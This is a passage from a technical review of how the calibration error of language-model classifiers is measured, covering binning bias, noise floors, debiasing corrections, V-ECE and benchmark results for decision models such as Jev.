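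The bandwidth matters as much as the number of bins in an ordinary diagram, but the user doesn't have to choose it. Błasiok and Nakkiran also define a smoothed version of the ECE, which never rises as the bandwidth grows. Their software uses the one bandwidth that equals the resulting smoothed ECE. A model with a larger calibration error therefore gets more smoothing.

This can hide detail for overconfident language models. The smoothed error is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which was 0.16 for Gemma4-26B-A4B on the text questions. The bandwidth would therefore be at least 0.16, which is wider than the range from 0.9 to 1. The curve could not show how accuracy differs between confidences of 0.95 and 0.999, so the magnified diagram of the top range is still needed.

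A kernel-smoothed curve can fall as confidence rises, unlike the isotonic version, but it assumes that accuracy changes gradually, so it blurs sudden jumps. The thickness of the line shows how many predictions lie nearby, and a shaded band shows the uncertainty. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses a similar diagram but lays a density plot of the confidences over the curve.

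When a model uses only a few distinct probabilities, Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend ordinary bins, one for each value. This often suits stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), chat models without reasoning stated confidence as a multiple of 5 per cent in 91.4 per cent of cases, compared with 61.1 per cent for reasoning models.

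## How bins and sample size distort the error

The ECE measured on a test set can be too high or too low. Chance raises it, because even a calibrated model's accuracy in a bin rarely equals its mean confidence exactly. Wide bins lower it, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel. Adding bins reduces this cancellation but increases the error from chance.

### Upward bias from chance

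Suppose a calibrated model makes 20 predictions with confidence 0.8. It gets 16 right on average, but it could easily get 14 or 18, and either result produces a gap of 0.1. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

If a bin has n_b predictions and a true accuracy of a, the observed accuracy has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n_b). The average distance from the mean of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap for a calibrated model is therefore about

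√(2a(1 − a) / (π n_b)).

With equally filled bins, this is also the expected ECE. The table gives its value for an accuracy of 0.8.

| Test items | 5 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 3,000 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 30,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

These values are noise floors, the average ECE of a model with no calibration error. Halving the floor takes four times as many items. Zhang and colleagues tested AnyJev on 300 items per model and task, so much of the 0.088 ECE that remained on the banking intents after they fitted a temperature could be due to chance. Averaging over eleven models doesn't remove that chance error.

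The floor is lower for very confident models, because a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.98 is rarely wrong. With 300 items and 15 bins, its floor is about 0.03.

The upward bias in ECE shrinks as the true error grows. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8. With 300 items in 15 equally filled bins, its ECE is about 0.112 on average, close to the true error of 0.1. A perfect correction would lower the confidence to 0.8 and the true error to zero, but the ECE would still be about 0.071. The measured improvement would be about 0.04 instead of 0.1, so a small test set can understate the benefit of recalibration.

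The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, has no such bias, because it keeps the signs and chance errors in opposite directions cancel.

### Downward bias from wide bins

Suppose a model makes 500 predictions with confidence 0.92, of which 98 per cent are right, and 500 with confidence 0.98, of which 92 per cent are right. Its true calibration error is 0.06. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 predictions fall in the last bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, an edge at 0.95 separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.06.

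Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, sampling error aside, the binned error is never higher than the true error. For any set of bins, they also constructed a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the probabilities are far too high for half the inputs and far too low for the other half, so the errors cancel.

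A real model is unlikely to behave so erratically, but a test set can't rule it out when almost every confidence is different. So checking such a model's calibration requires assuming that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. This assumption isn't needed if the model uses only a few distinct confidences, because each can have its own bin.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden errors in practice by recalibrating an image classifier and measuring its root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. More bins also raise the noise floor, so an increase like this is evidence of hidden errors only if it is larger than the increase in the floor.

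### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins work badly when most confidences are above 0.9, as they often are with language models. Take 1,000 invented predictions in three groups:

| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 | 100 | Same as confidence |
| About 0.92 | 300 | 0.97 |
| About 0.99 | 600 | 0.93 |

The true calibration error is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.051. With ten equal-width bins, the 900 confident predictions share one bin, where their errors partly cancel and contribute only 0.021. The other 100 are calibrated but spread over five bins of 20 each, which add about 0.008 by chance. The average ECE is thus about 0.029. Equal-width bins cause both distortions because they group most of the predictions together and leave too few in each of the other bins for a reliable estimate.

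Ten equal-count bins hold 100 predictions each. One bin covers the range from 0.4 to 0.9, three cover the second group, and six cover the third. With these bins, the average ECE is about 0.055, which is much closer to the true value.

Equal-count bins have drawbacks too. The lowest bin in this example is so wide that overconfidence at 0.8 could cancel underconfidence at 0.5. The bin edges also depend on each model's confidences, so two models tested on the same items get different bins. And when hundreds of predictions have exactly the same confidence, splitting them into several bins adds noise without adding information.

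Such ties are common when models state their own confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and most answers fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, changing from 10 to 20 equal-width bins changed the ECE by up to about 13 per cent of its value. If bins include their upper edges, 95 and 100 share a bin when there are 10 bins but not when there are 20.

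### How many bins to use

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived an upper limit for both errors together. With B equal-width bins and n test items, the ECE differs from the true calibration error, on average, by at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n),

where L is the steepest rate at which accuracy can change with confidence. The first term allows for errors hidden inside bins and falls as B grows, while the second allows for chance and rises. The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. The limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many items. Equal-count bins have the same rate.

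This result shows how the number of bins should grow but doesn't give an exact number, because L is unknown. If L is 1, the limit for 3,000 items is lowest at about 33 bins, where it is still 0.18. That is larger than most calibration errors anyone would want to measure, but the actual error is usually much smaller than this worst case.

Other papers use simpler rules to choose the number of bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models on four-option questions, uses equal-count bins and Sturges's rule, which sets their number to the base-2 logarithm of n plus one, rounded up. Posocco and Bonnefoy use the square root of n. The table gives the number of bins under each rule, with the noise floor for an accuracy of 0.8 in brackets. The first row uses the cube root of n, although Futami and Fujisawa's result allows any multiple of it.

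| Rule | 300 items | 3,000 items | 30,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root | 7 (0.049) | 14 (0.022) | 31 (0.010) |
| Sturges | 10 (0.058) | 13 (0.021) | 16 (0.007) |
| Square root | 17 (0.076) | 55 (0.043) | 173 (0.024) |

For test sets of a few thousand items, the first two rules give close to the usual 10 or 15 bins. The square-root rule gives a much higher floor. Keeping a fixed number of items per bin is worse still, because collecting more data never lowers the floor. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds the same for a squared version of the error, whose bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of items.

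### Measuring the bias by simulation

With real data nobody knows the true calibration error, so it is hard to tell how wrong an estimate is. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues got around this with simulated data in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022, first posted in 2020). They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted two smooth curves to each, one for the distribution of the confidences and one for accuracy at each confidence. These curves determine an exact calibration error. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves, estimated the error of each set with several methods, and compared each method's average with the exact value. They used the root-mean-square version of the error throughout.

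The standard method, which uses 15 equal-width bins, could overestimate or underestimate the calibration error, and its bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With 200 items, a measured error of 12 per cent could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8 per cent, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image collections, especially where the confidences were most concentrated near 1.

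They also found that the bias can lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, they asked which of three methods was best: temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The choice based on standard ECE matched the choice based on their best estimate of the truth for three classifiers, about what picking at random would achieve. The choice based on their own method, the monotonic sweep, matched for seven.

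Ten classifiers is a small sample, and the "truth" here came from fitted curves that always rise with confidence, which the sweep also assumes. Still, there is good reason to expect such mistakes. Temperature scaling produces a continuous range of values, so more of its errors can cancel out within a bin than with histogram binning, which produces only a few distinct values. Comparing their ECEs can therefore unfairly favour temperature scaling.

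Roelofs and colleagues also measured how many items are needed to detect miscalibration with a test that wrongly flags a calibrated model only 5 per cent of the time. With confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, detecting a calibration error of 2 per cent took more than 10,000 items, even with the sweep. With fewer than 500 items, only errors above 10 per cent were reliably detectable. A few hundred labelled messages can therefore show a bank that its classifier is badly overconfident, but they are too few to confirm good calibration.

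### Corrections for the bias

No method can remove the bias completely. Berta and colleagues prove this for a model whose confidence is always 0.5. If its true accuracy is θ, its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at 0.5. The average value of any estimate computed from n labels is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials have no corners, so every estimator is biased for some values of θ.

The squared error has no corner, so a correction is possible within each bin. The average squared gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed accuracy. The debiased estimate, which comes from weather forecasting, subtracts an estimate of that variance:

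(confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n_b − 1).

Suppose two bins each have 20 predictions with confidence 0.8, and the model gets 18 right in one and 15 in the other. The squared gaps are 0.0100 and 0.0025, and the corrections are 0.0047 and 0.0099. Subtracting the corrections leaves an average of −0.001, so these bins provide no evidence of miscalibration.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of items needed for a reliable debiased estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas without the correction it grows with the number of bins itself. The correction makes it practical to use more bins, which reduces the downward bias, but it doesn't recover errors that cancel inside a bin. It applies to the squared error. For the ordinary ECE, Kumar and colleagues proposed another correction that worked well in their experiments, but they had no proof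 for it.

The monotonic sweep instead chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, then uses the previous number of bins. If true accuracy rises with confidence, a drop between neighbouring bins is probably noise caused by bins that are too small. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the sweep's average bias was about 30 per cent smaller than that of the debiased estimate. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimate was better because the sweep used too many bins.

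*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* uses the sweep, which suits models whose accuracy rises with confidence. It would fail on the example with confidences of 0.92 and 0.98. With two bins, accuracy falls from 98 to 92 per cent as confidence rises, so the sweep would return to one bin and give an ECE of zero.

Kernel smoothing, which replaces bins with a moving average, has the same trade-off, because a narrow bandwidth fits noise and a wide one hides real errors. Roelofs and colleagues tested one kernel method that had the lowest bias of all the methods they tested for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the highest for realistic ones. Its rule for choosing the bandwidth had worked on simpler artificial data.

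### Fitting a curve to the test set

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) prove in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...* that computing the ECE is equivalent to fitting a line with a slope of 1 in each bin, choosing its height by least squares, and averaging the distance from the diagonal. For instance, if mean confidence in a bin is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.70, the line runs 0.15 below the diagonal throughout the bin.

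This curve is a strange choice, since it jumps at every bin edge and has the same slope everywhere else. Any recalibration method could provide a better one. To estimate the error, one fits the method on the test set and averages the distance between the original and recalibrated confidences. This estimate has the same two biases. A flexible curve fits noise in the labels and inflates the error, while a rigid one can't follow the true curve and may miss real miscalibration.

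Treating the ECE as a fitted curve also lets one choose the number of bins by cross-validation. One fits the curve on part of the test set with different numbers of bins, then keeps the number whose curve best predicts whether the classifier is correct on the remaining items.

Kängsepp and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million artificial images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. They estimated the true curves from a million images and gave each method only 1,000 to 10,000. The best method depended on the purpose:

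- For the curve itself, continuous piecewise linear curves were the most accurate. Their average distance from the true curve was 0.0063, compared with 0.0095 for 15 equal-count bins.
- For the size of the confidence calibration error, beta calibration, a curve with three parameters, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.0044. Fifteen equal-count bins with a debiasing correction also did well, even though their curves were poor.
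- For ranking six recalibration methods from best to worst, isotonic regression did best. Its ranking for confidence calibration had a correlation of 0.66 with the true one.

The classifiers in this comparison were already recalibrated, so their remaining errors were small. A correlation of 0.66 is still modest, which suggests that small differences in ECE between good recalibration methods mean little.

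### V-ECE

V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, also uses a recalibrator but tests it on items not used to fit it. If a model is calibrated, no correction based on its probabilities can lower its average loss on new items, so the greatest possible reduction measures the calibration error.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8. The average squared difference between confidence and correctness is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 reduces it to 0.16, the lowest possible value. The reduction of 0.01 is the square of the original 0.1 gap between confidence and accuracy.

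The squared difference gives the squared calibration error, but most people report the absolute one. Berta and colleagues designed a loss whose greatest possible reduction is the absolute gap. For confidence calibration, the calculation is simple:

1. Split the test set into five parts and fit a recalibrator on four of them.
2. For each item in the fifth part, check whether the recalibrator would raise or lower the confidence.
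3. If it would raise it, record correctness (1 or 0) minus confidence. If it would lower it, record confidence minus correctness.
4. Repeat until each part has served as the fifth, and average the recorded values. If the average is negative, report zero.

In the example, if the recalibrator lowers the confidence, each correct answer contributes −0.1 and each wrong one contributes 0.9. The average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.1, the true gap. If the recalibrator raises the confidence instead, the average is −0.1. The size of the correction doesn't matter, so a crude recalibrator is good enough if it gets the direction right.

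At any confidence, the expected result is therefore the true gap if the direction is right and minus the true gap if it is wrong. Neither is larger than the true gap, so before negative estimates are set to zero, the estimate is on average at most the true calibration error. The argument depends on choosing the direction without using the labels of the items in the fifth part. The ordinary ECE does a similar calculation in each bin but uses the same labels to choose the direction and measure the gap, so every chance gap counts as positive.

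Replacing negative averages with zero can break this guarantee, but by no more than the standard deviation of the estimate. A single estimate can also be too high by chance. A clearly positive V-ECE is still good evidence of miscalibration, but a value near zero is weaker evidence of good calibration because the recalibrator may have missed the error.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on the outputs of 344 classifiers for tabular data, 176 with two classes and 168 with 3 to 26. So that they would know the true error, they used another model to learn how often each class occurred for given predicted probabilities, then drew new labels from those frequencies.

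V-ECE was the most accurate of five methods at estimating the calibration error of the whole probability vector. For the absolute version, its median estimate was 72 per cent of the true error. It overestimated the error in only 5 to 10 per cent of the tests, while an existing kernel method did so in 99 per cent.

V-ECE's advantage was much smaller with two classes. On absolute error, V-ECE with beta calibration was slightly ahead, and the default version was statistically tied with an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins. Confidence calibration has the same two-class form, so V-ECE may add little accuracy for someone who measures only that. Its main benefit is that it tends to underestimate the calibration error, whereas most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated it in 69 to 98 per cent of the tests. None of the classifiers was a language model, and the results could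 differ for one whose confidences are nearly all close to 1.

### A procedure for checking an ECE

An ordinary ECE is still useful if the evaluator checks how much of it could be due to chance and the choice of bins. The example below uses the 1,000 invented predictions from the earlier calculation, which had an ECE of 0.095.

1. **Fix the bins before looking at the results.** Ten or fifteen equal-count bins are a reasonable choice for a few thousand items. If the model uses only a few distinct confidences, use one bin for each. Trying several schemes and reporting the lowest ECE would make any model look better than it is.

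2. **Compute the noise floor.** Simulate a calibrated model as for consistency bars, by drawing random results from the model's own confidences, and compute the ECE with the same bins. Repeat this 1,000 times. In the example, the average is about 0.016 and values above 0.03 are rare, so the measured 0.095 is clear evidence of miscalibration. If the measured ECE is below the 95th percentile of the simulated values, the test set provides no good evidence of miscalibration.

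3. **Compute a bootstrap interval.** Draw 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test items, with replacement, and compute the ECE of each. The range containing the middle 95 per cent is the interval, about 0.07 to 0.12 in the example.

4. **Repeat with other bins.** Try fewer and more bins, and both equal widths and equal counts, with a new noise floor for each. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does this for its main results, repeating a ten-bin ECE with equal-count bins and a smoothed estimate. If the ECE rises by much more than the floor when the bins get narrower, the wider bins were hiding errors.

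5. **Compare models on the same items.** An ECE of 0.07 on 300 items and one of 0.02 on 3,000 could both come from perfectly calibrated models. For two models tested on the same items, use the same bootstrap samples for both and compute the difference in ECE each time. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the test doesn't establish which model is better calibrated.

The bootstrap interval can't replace the noise floor. The measured ECE is almost never exactly zero, so the interval will exclude zero even for a calibrated model. Resampling also adds noise to that already in the test set, so for a calibrated model with a floor of 0.071, the bootstrap samples would have an average ECE of about 0.10. The interval is more reliable when the ECE is far above the floor, as in the example.

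Comparing several corrections for the same model doesn't require bins. Kängsepp and colleagues prove that the difference in expected squared error between two corrected confidences equals the difference in their squared distances from the true accuracy. The correction with the lower Brier score for correctness on new items is therefore probably closer to the true accuracy, and this comparison has neither of the two biases.

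## What tests of language-model classifiers have found

### Pretrained models

Two older results remain influential, although the models involved are out of date. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt presented the options in a suitable format. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that a pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test but less so after post-training, the training that makes a language model follow instructions and suit human preferences.

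Pretraining encourages calibration because it minimises the NLL of the next token, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. But the effect depends on how well the model fits its training text and how closely the test resembles that text. More recent pretrained models have had an ECE as low as 0.023 on one multiple-choice benchmark and as high as 0.150 on another.

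### How preference training can raise confidence

Much post-training rewards a model for answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. This can raise confidence without raising accuracy:

1. For a certain kind of message, a pretrained model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classes occur in exactly those proportions. The model is calibrated.
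2. During preference training, the model writes one answer and receives a reward for it. Suppose the reward is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other.
3. If the model picks its answers with the original probabilities, its average reward is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If it always picks the most likely class, the average is 0.6. Training therefore moves probability to that class.
4. Most methods also penalise the model for moving far from its original probabilities. With the usual penalty, the best new probability of a class is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the average reward for that class and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, the new probabilities are about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01.

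The predicted class is unchanged and still right 60 per cent of the time, but the confidence has risen from 0.60 to 0.89.

The arithmetic is sound, but the idea that it explains what happened to GPT-4 or any other particular model is conjecture. Raters usually compare whole replies, so the effect would have to carry over to the probabilities of single labels. Raters may also prefer replies that sound sure, which could raise the model's confidence in a different way.

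A reward based on a strictly proper score would remove the incentive in step 3, because reporting the true probabilities would then give the highest expected reward. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release and describes two open decision models whose developers added the Brier score to the usual training loss. Jev's Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions may work similarly, but TypeSafe has not published the reward it uses.

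### Instruction tuning in many languages

Instruction tuning in its simplest form uses no reward and only trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* found in January 2026 that it can still make a model overconfident. The researchers tuned three pretrained models on sets of instructions mostly in widely spoken languages, then tested them on GlobalMMLU (four-option questions in 42 languages) and MMLU-ProX (questions with up to ten options in 29 languages). They scored the text of each option and normalised the scores to get probabilities. The table gives the ECE before and after tuning on two of the instruction sets.

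| Model | Benchmark | Pretrained | Tuned on Tulu 3 | Tuned on OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.317 |
| Mistral-7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Gemma2-2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.171 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.159 |

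The ECE rose by 0.012 to 0.266 in ten of the twelve comparisons and fell slightly for Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX. The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their exact sizes, because the highest ECE, 0.317, is hard to reconcile with the study's root-mean-square error.

Accuracy on GlobalMMLU rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so most of the added confidence there was unjustified. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. On MMLU-ProX, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, which may be why the ECE changed less for two of the three models.

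The study suggests that tuning makes a model's internal representations of different inputs less varied, but it did not test this explanation. As a remedy, it tested label smoothing, which trains the model towards targets that spread a small share of the probability evenly over all possible tokens. When that share was 10 per cent, all the tuned models had an ECE between 0.032 and 0.046 on GlobalMMLU and lost almost no accuracy. Someone who uses a finished model can't apply label smoothing, because it requires repeating the tuning.

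Some post-trained models are much better calibrated than others. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* applied label scoring to two instruction-tuned models on the same 22 data sets. Gemma-4-E4B had an average confidence of 0.936, an accuracy of 72.8 per cent and an ECE of 0.208. The larger Qwen3.8-27B had an ECE of 0.063.

### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can include a few messages with their correct classes before the message to classify. The best-known result on these examples dates from 2021, when Zhao and colleagues found that they could bias a model's probabilities towards labels that were common among the examples or came near the end of the prompt. To correct for this, they proposed estimating the bias from content-free inputs, a method the AnyJev study later tested.

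This kind of bias may not show up in the ordinary ECE, because errors in different predicted classes can cancel, so anyone who adds examples to a prompt should check the most frequent predicted classes separately. They should also fit any recalibration with the same examples in the same order, because changing the examples or their order changes the probabilities.

It is unclear how much of this still applies. The largest recent tests of decision models used prompts without examples, so they can't show how examples affect current models.

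### Emotions in ten data sets

The most detailed comparison of decision models with other classifiers is by Piccolo and colleagues (November 2026). They tested the classifiers on 12,633 texts from ten data sets of tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts, and online comments in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Each text expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear. Each decision model and language model answered four versions of the question, all in Italian. The versions listed the emotions in different orders, so that each emotion appeared once in every position.

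The researchers compared these systems with two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, which are smaller models that score a text against a fixed set of classes. They trained a copy of each encoder on each data set and tested it on that data set and on the others. XLM-EMO's results cover only eight data sets because its earlier training had included the other two.

The table gives average results with 15 equal-width bins. For the recalibrated values, Piccolo and colleagues fitted a temperature on one half of each test set and measured the error on the other half. The Brier score is the version that ranges from 0 to 2.

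| System | ECE as returned | ECE recalibrated | Brier as returned | Brier recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| **Label scoring** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |
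| **Encoders trained on the same data set** | | | | |
| tabularisai | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| XLM-EMO | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| **Encoders trained on another data set** | | | | |
| tabularisai | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |

Before recalibration, all three decision models were better calibrated than the encoders, even those trained on the same data set. The encoders were very overconfident and needed an average temperature of 2.8. Jev and OpenAI Decisions needed about 1.4, and Strands Decider, which was slightly underconfident, needed 0.8. After recalibration, the difference in ECE between the decision models and the encoders trained on the same data set was no longer distinguishable from zero. The decision models were still better calibrated than encoders trained on other data sets in five of six comparisons.

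The recalibrated ECE values are close to what chance alone would produce for a perfectly calibrated model. The test sets had between 163 and about 3,100 texts. On sets of these sizes, a perfectly calibrated model with 80 per cent accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.05 if its predictions filled 15 bins equally, or less if most of them fell in a few bins. Most of the remaining error could therefore be chance, and the order of the systems in that column means little without a paired test.

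Recalibration requires labels from the data the model will classify. Piccolo and colleagues also fitted each encoder's temperature on texts from its own data set and applied it to the others. This lowered the ECE from 0.226 to 0.120 for tabularisai and from 0.195 to 0.101 for XLM-EMO, compared with 0.059 for a temperature fitted on the new data. The transferred temperatures averaged 2.1, which was evidently too low for unfamiliar texts. Even after this correction, the encoders were slightly worse calibrated than the uncorrected decision models.

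Comparing Strands Decider 2B with Qwen3.5-2B helps to separate the effect of a decision model's training from that of its output format. Both start from the same pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and label scoring gives Qwen the same kind of output. Strands Decider had a lower ECE both before recalibration (0.088 against 0.104) and after it (0.037 against 0.058), and both differences were statistically significant. But its developers had trained it partly to imitate the larger Qwen3.5-4B, which, with label scoring, had the lowest ECE of all the systems before recalibration, 0.074. A user who can run Qwen3.5-4B can therefore get probabilities at least as good as these without a decision model.

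Tang and Zheng describe a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy learned to write its answer and another learned to return probabilities directly. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.050.

### Decision models on tasks with many classes

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* also covers tasks with many more classes than emotion classification, again using 15 equal-width bins. The table gives results for six of its data sets, with label scoring for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B.

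| Data set | Classes | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE | Gemma's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (intents) | 151 | 89.5% | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.243 |
| BANKING77 (intents) | 77 | 79.7% | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.267 |
| Language identification | 20 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| SIB-200 (topics in 205 languages) | 7 | 81.5% | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.177 |
| Emotion | 6 | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.249 | 0.401 |
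| Financial PhraseBank (sentiment) | 3 | 73.0% | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.326 |

The difficulty of the task mattered more to Jev's calibration than the length of the list. Jev's ECE was about eleven times as high with the six emotions as with the 151 intents, so a long list doesn't in itself cause poor calibration. Over the 22 data sets on which Jev chose from a list, lower accuracy went with a higher ECE (a rank correlation of −0.83), and Jev was overconfident on 20 of them. Someone with a hard task should therefore expect a worse ECE than a benchmark's average.

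On BANKING77, Jev's ECE of 0.087 is well above the noise floor of about 0.02 for a test set of 3,076 messages. It is much lower than the average of 0.251 that the AnyJev study found for label scoring on only 20 of the intents. Jev's confidence also helped find errors, since accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent on the half of the messages with the highest confidence.

Other tests of Jev found ECEs in the same range. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* used ten bins to measure the ECE of three decision models on lists with exactly one correct option. When the models chose a software tool from lists of 5 to 15, the ECE was 0.08 for Jev, 0.09 for Liquid AI's d1 and 0.14 for OpenAI's model. When they identified which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case violated, it was 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 respectively. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports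 an ECE of 0.063 for Jev on 1,373 medical examination questions. On a set of complex diagnostic cases, however, the AUROC was 0.645, so Jev's confidence was of little help in finding errors.

Duan and colleagues compared 25 model configurations on 10,938 questions from many fields. Jev's ECE was 0.053. Two open models, Intern-Decision-4B and SII-Decision-27B, did better, with ECEs of 0.015 each. Duan and colleagues built SII-Decision-27B. Conventional language models that wrote out their probabilities had ECEs between 0.078 and 0.253. Letting these models reason first lowered the ECE of every one tested both with and without reasoning. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.101.

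### Questions with known odds

A model's probability for a single question can be checked when the question is about dice, coins or counted objects, because the exact odds follow from the text. Benchmarks usually record only one correct answer per question, which isn't enough to tell whether a probability of 0.6 was right for that question.

Jev does badly on questions whose correct probabilities can be calculated from the numbers given. Duan and colleagues wrote 100 such questions, each with four options. Jev picked the most likely option every time, but gave it an average probability of 0.89 when the true average was 0.36. On another 100 questions, where a clue changed the odds, it picked the most likely option only 67 times. On the questions without clues, the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B wrote for the most likely option were within 3 percentage points of the truth on average. With reasoning,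 its average error was below 1 point on both sets.

Other researchers found the same problem with simpler questions. According to *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Liu's blog post *Does Jev play dice?* (September 2026) found that Jev gave unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die. *Bongard* (2026), which introduces a rival decision model, reports that Jev gave "heads" a probability of 0.80 for a coin flip, while the new model gave it 0.500.

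*Intern-Decision* (2026) includes the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door that is empty. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. Jev gave switching a probability of 0.82, and the new model gave it 0.65, close to the correct 0.67. A temperature of 1.99, which the developers had fitted on other questions, improved the new model's results overall but lowered this probability to 0.58, which shows that a single temperature can make an accurate probability worse.

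These results are consistent with Jev's low ECE on benchmarks, because calibration is a property of a whole set of questions. Adding the 100 questions without clues to the 279,925 answers in the test on 22 data sets would raise the ECE by at most 0.0002. Unlike the outcome of a die roll, the answer to most benchmark questions can be determined from the text or general knowledge, and the model's confidence reflects how often it gets such questions right.

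When two bank intents fit a message equally well, each should get about half the probability, but a decision model may give nearly all of it to one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* tested an extreme case by offering five identical copies of a correct option, each of which should get a probability of 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to the copies was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the data set. For Liquid's and OpenAI's models, the gap was 37 to 79 points, and they chose the first copy in 76 to 98 per cent of their answers.

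In the same study, some lists contained no correct option. Jev and d1 still answered, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. When the list included "none of the above" and the other options were unrelated to the question, all three models chose "none of the above" at least 93 per cent of the time. They chose it for only 7 to 37 per cent of the legal cases, where the other options were plausible. An option for messages that fit no intent is therefore useful, but models won't choose it for every such message.

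### Why the results disagree

Jev's ECE is 0.028 in one study and 0.098 in another, mostly because the tasks differ, but also because the studies average their results differently. The 0.028 figure pools all the answers from 22 data sets, and 63 per cent of those answers come from three large data sets on which Jev was well calibrated. Giving every data set equal weight, as Piccolo and colleagues do, raises the figure to 0.061. The pooled figure describes calibration on a typical answer in the collection rather than on a typical data set. Small data sets also add more chance error to an equally weighted average than to a pooled one.

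The way probabilities are obtained from a model can affect calibration as much as the choice of model. Qwen3.8-27B had an ECE of 0.063 with label scoring in the study of 22 data sets, but 0.170 in Duan and colleagues' study, where it wrote out its probabilities without reasoning. The two studies also used different questions, so the readout method may not explain the whole difference.

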